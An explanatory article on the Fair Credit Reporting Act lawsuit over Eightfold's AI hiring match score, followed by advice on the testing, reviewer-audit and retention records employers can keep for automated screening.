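Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik claim that Eightfold's 0-to-5 match score is a consumer report, like a background check, and that applicants therefore have rights over it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They do not claim that the score is biased or wrong. The Act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. The reports must bear on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and employment is one of the purposes covered.

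The dispute depends largely on where the data comes from and who is using it. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold adds social media profiles, location data and internet activity to what applicants submit. The complaint cites 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which said the Act could cover a score if its developer used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The Bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, which weakens the guidance's authority but does not change the Act.

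Eightfold replies that it sells software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally shared or customers provided, according to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*. A narrow reading of the Act has some precedent. In 2015, a California federal judge held that LinkedIn's lists of a candidate's possible references were not consumer reports, according to Mintz (2015), though those lists contained no score. Eightfold's position looks fairly strong if it only compares a submitted CV with a job description, but the company looks much more like a reporting agency if it builds profiles from outside sources and carries them from one employer to another.

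The case has moved to federal court, where Eightfold's motion to dismiss has been awaiting a decision since July 2026. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reported in early October that the court had made no findings.

If the applicants win, both Eightfold and employers will have duties. An employer must get written permission before obtaining a consumer report. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give that person a copy of it and a summary of their rights. Eightfold, as the reporting company, must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and investigate disputed information. Willful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 each, so a class of a million applicants could claim at least $100 million.

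Even then, disputing the score could be difficult. An applicant can prove that a report omits her last job, but not that a 2.5 should have been a 3. The Act also lets reporting companies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, so applicants might see the score only in the copy of the report that the employer must give them before rejecting them.

### Records of testing and review

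Employers may have to account for their screening even in cases they win. In *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) describe two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. They add that such cases can still raise questions about what the screening involved. No single rule requires all the records in this table, but together they would let an employer answer most of those questions.

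| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| Each applicant's original file, extracted facts, score, tool version and cutoff on the day | Whether the tool scored this person, and on what facts |
| The outcome chosen, with its date and source | What the score was supposed to predict |
| Reliability table with the number of people in each group, and results by sex, race and age where lawful | That the employer tested the score, and how precisely |
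| Which records the employer used to fit a correction and which to test it | That the test was independent |
| Results for low-scored applicants advanced by lottery | That the test covered people the tool would have rejected |
| Changes made after each test | That the employer acted on what it found |
| The reviewer's own rating, with the time of the rating and the time the system revealed the score | That the reviewer formed an independent view |
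| Reviewers' training, authority and access to the original file | That they could have changed the result |
| Overrides, reasons and later outcomes | That they sometimes did change it, and whether they were right |

The employer should have access to the scores and logs under its contract with the supplier, because it can't disclose or defend a score that only the supplier holds.

A signature on every rejection is weak evidence of review. If the log shows that a recruiter confirmed 430 rejections in 20 minutes, she spent less than three seconds on each, on average. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the tool may have been right. The employer can test reviewers directly by adding files with known errors, such as a missing licence or a lost page of work history. If the reviewers catch 17 of 20 errors, the Wilson interval for their true detection rate runs from 64% to 95%,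 which is good evidence that they are reading the files.

The employer must also decide how long to keep these records. US federal rules generally require employers to keep hiring records for one year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge. California requires four years for data from automated hiring systems. People can bring claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act up to five years after a violation, so an employer that uses a score like Eightfold's has a reason to keep its records that long. In the EU, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. An employer there should set a deletion date for each kind of record and keep the reliability tables, which need not identify anyone, after it deletes the applicants' files.
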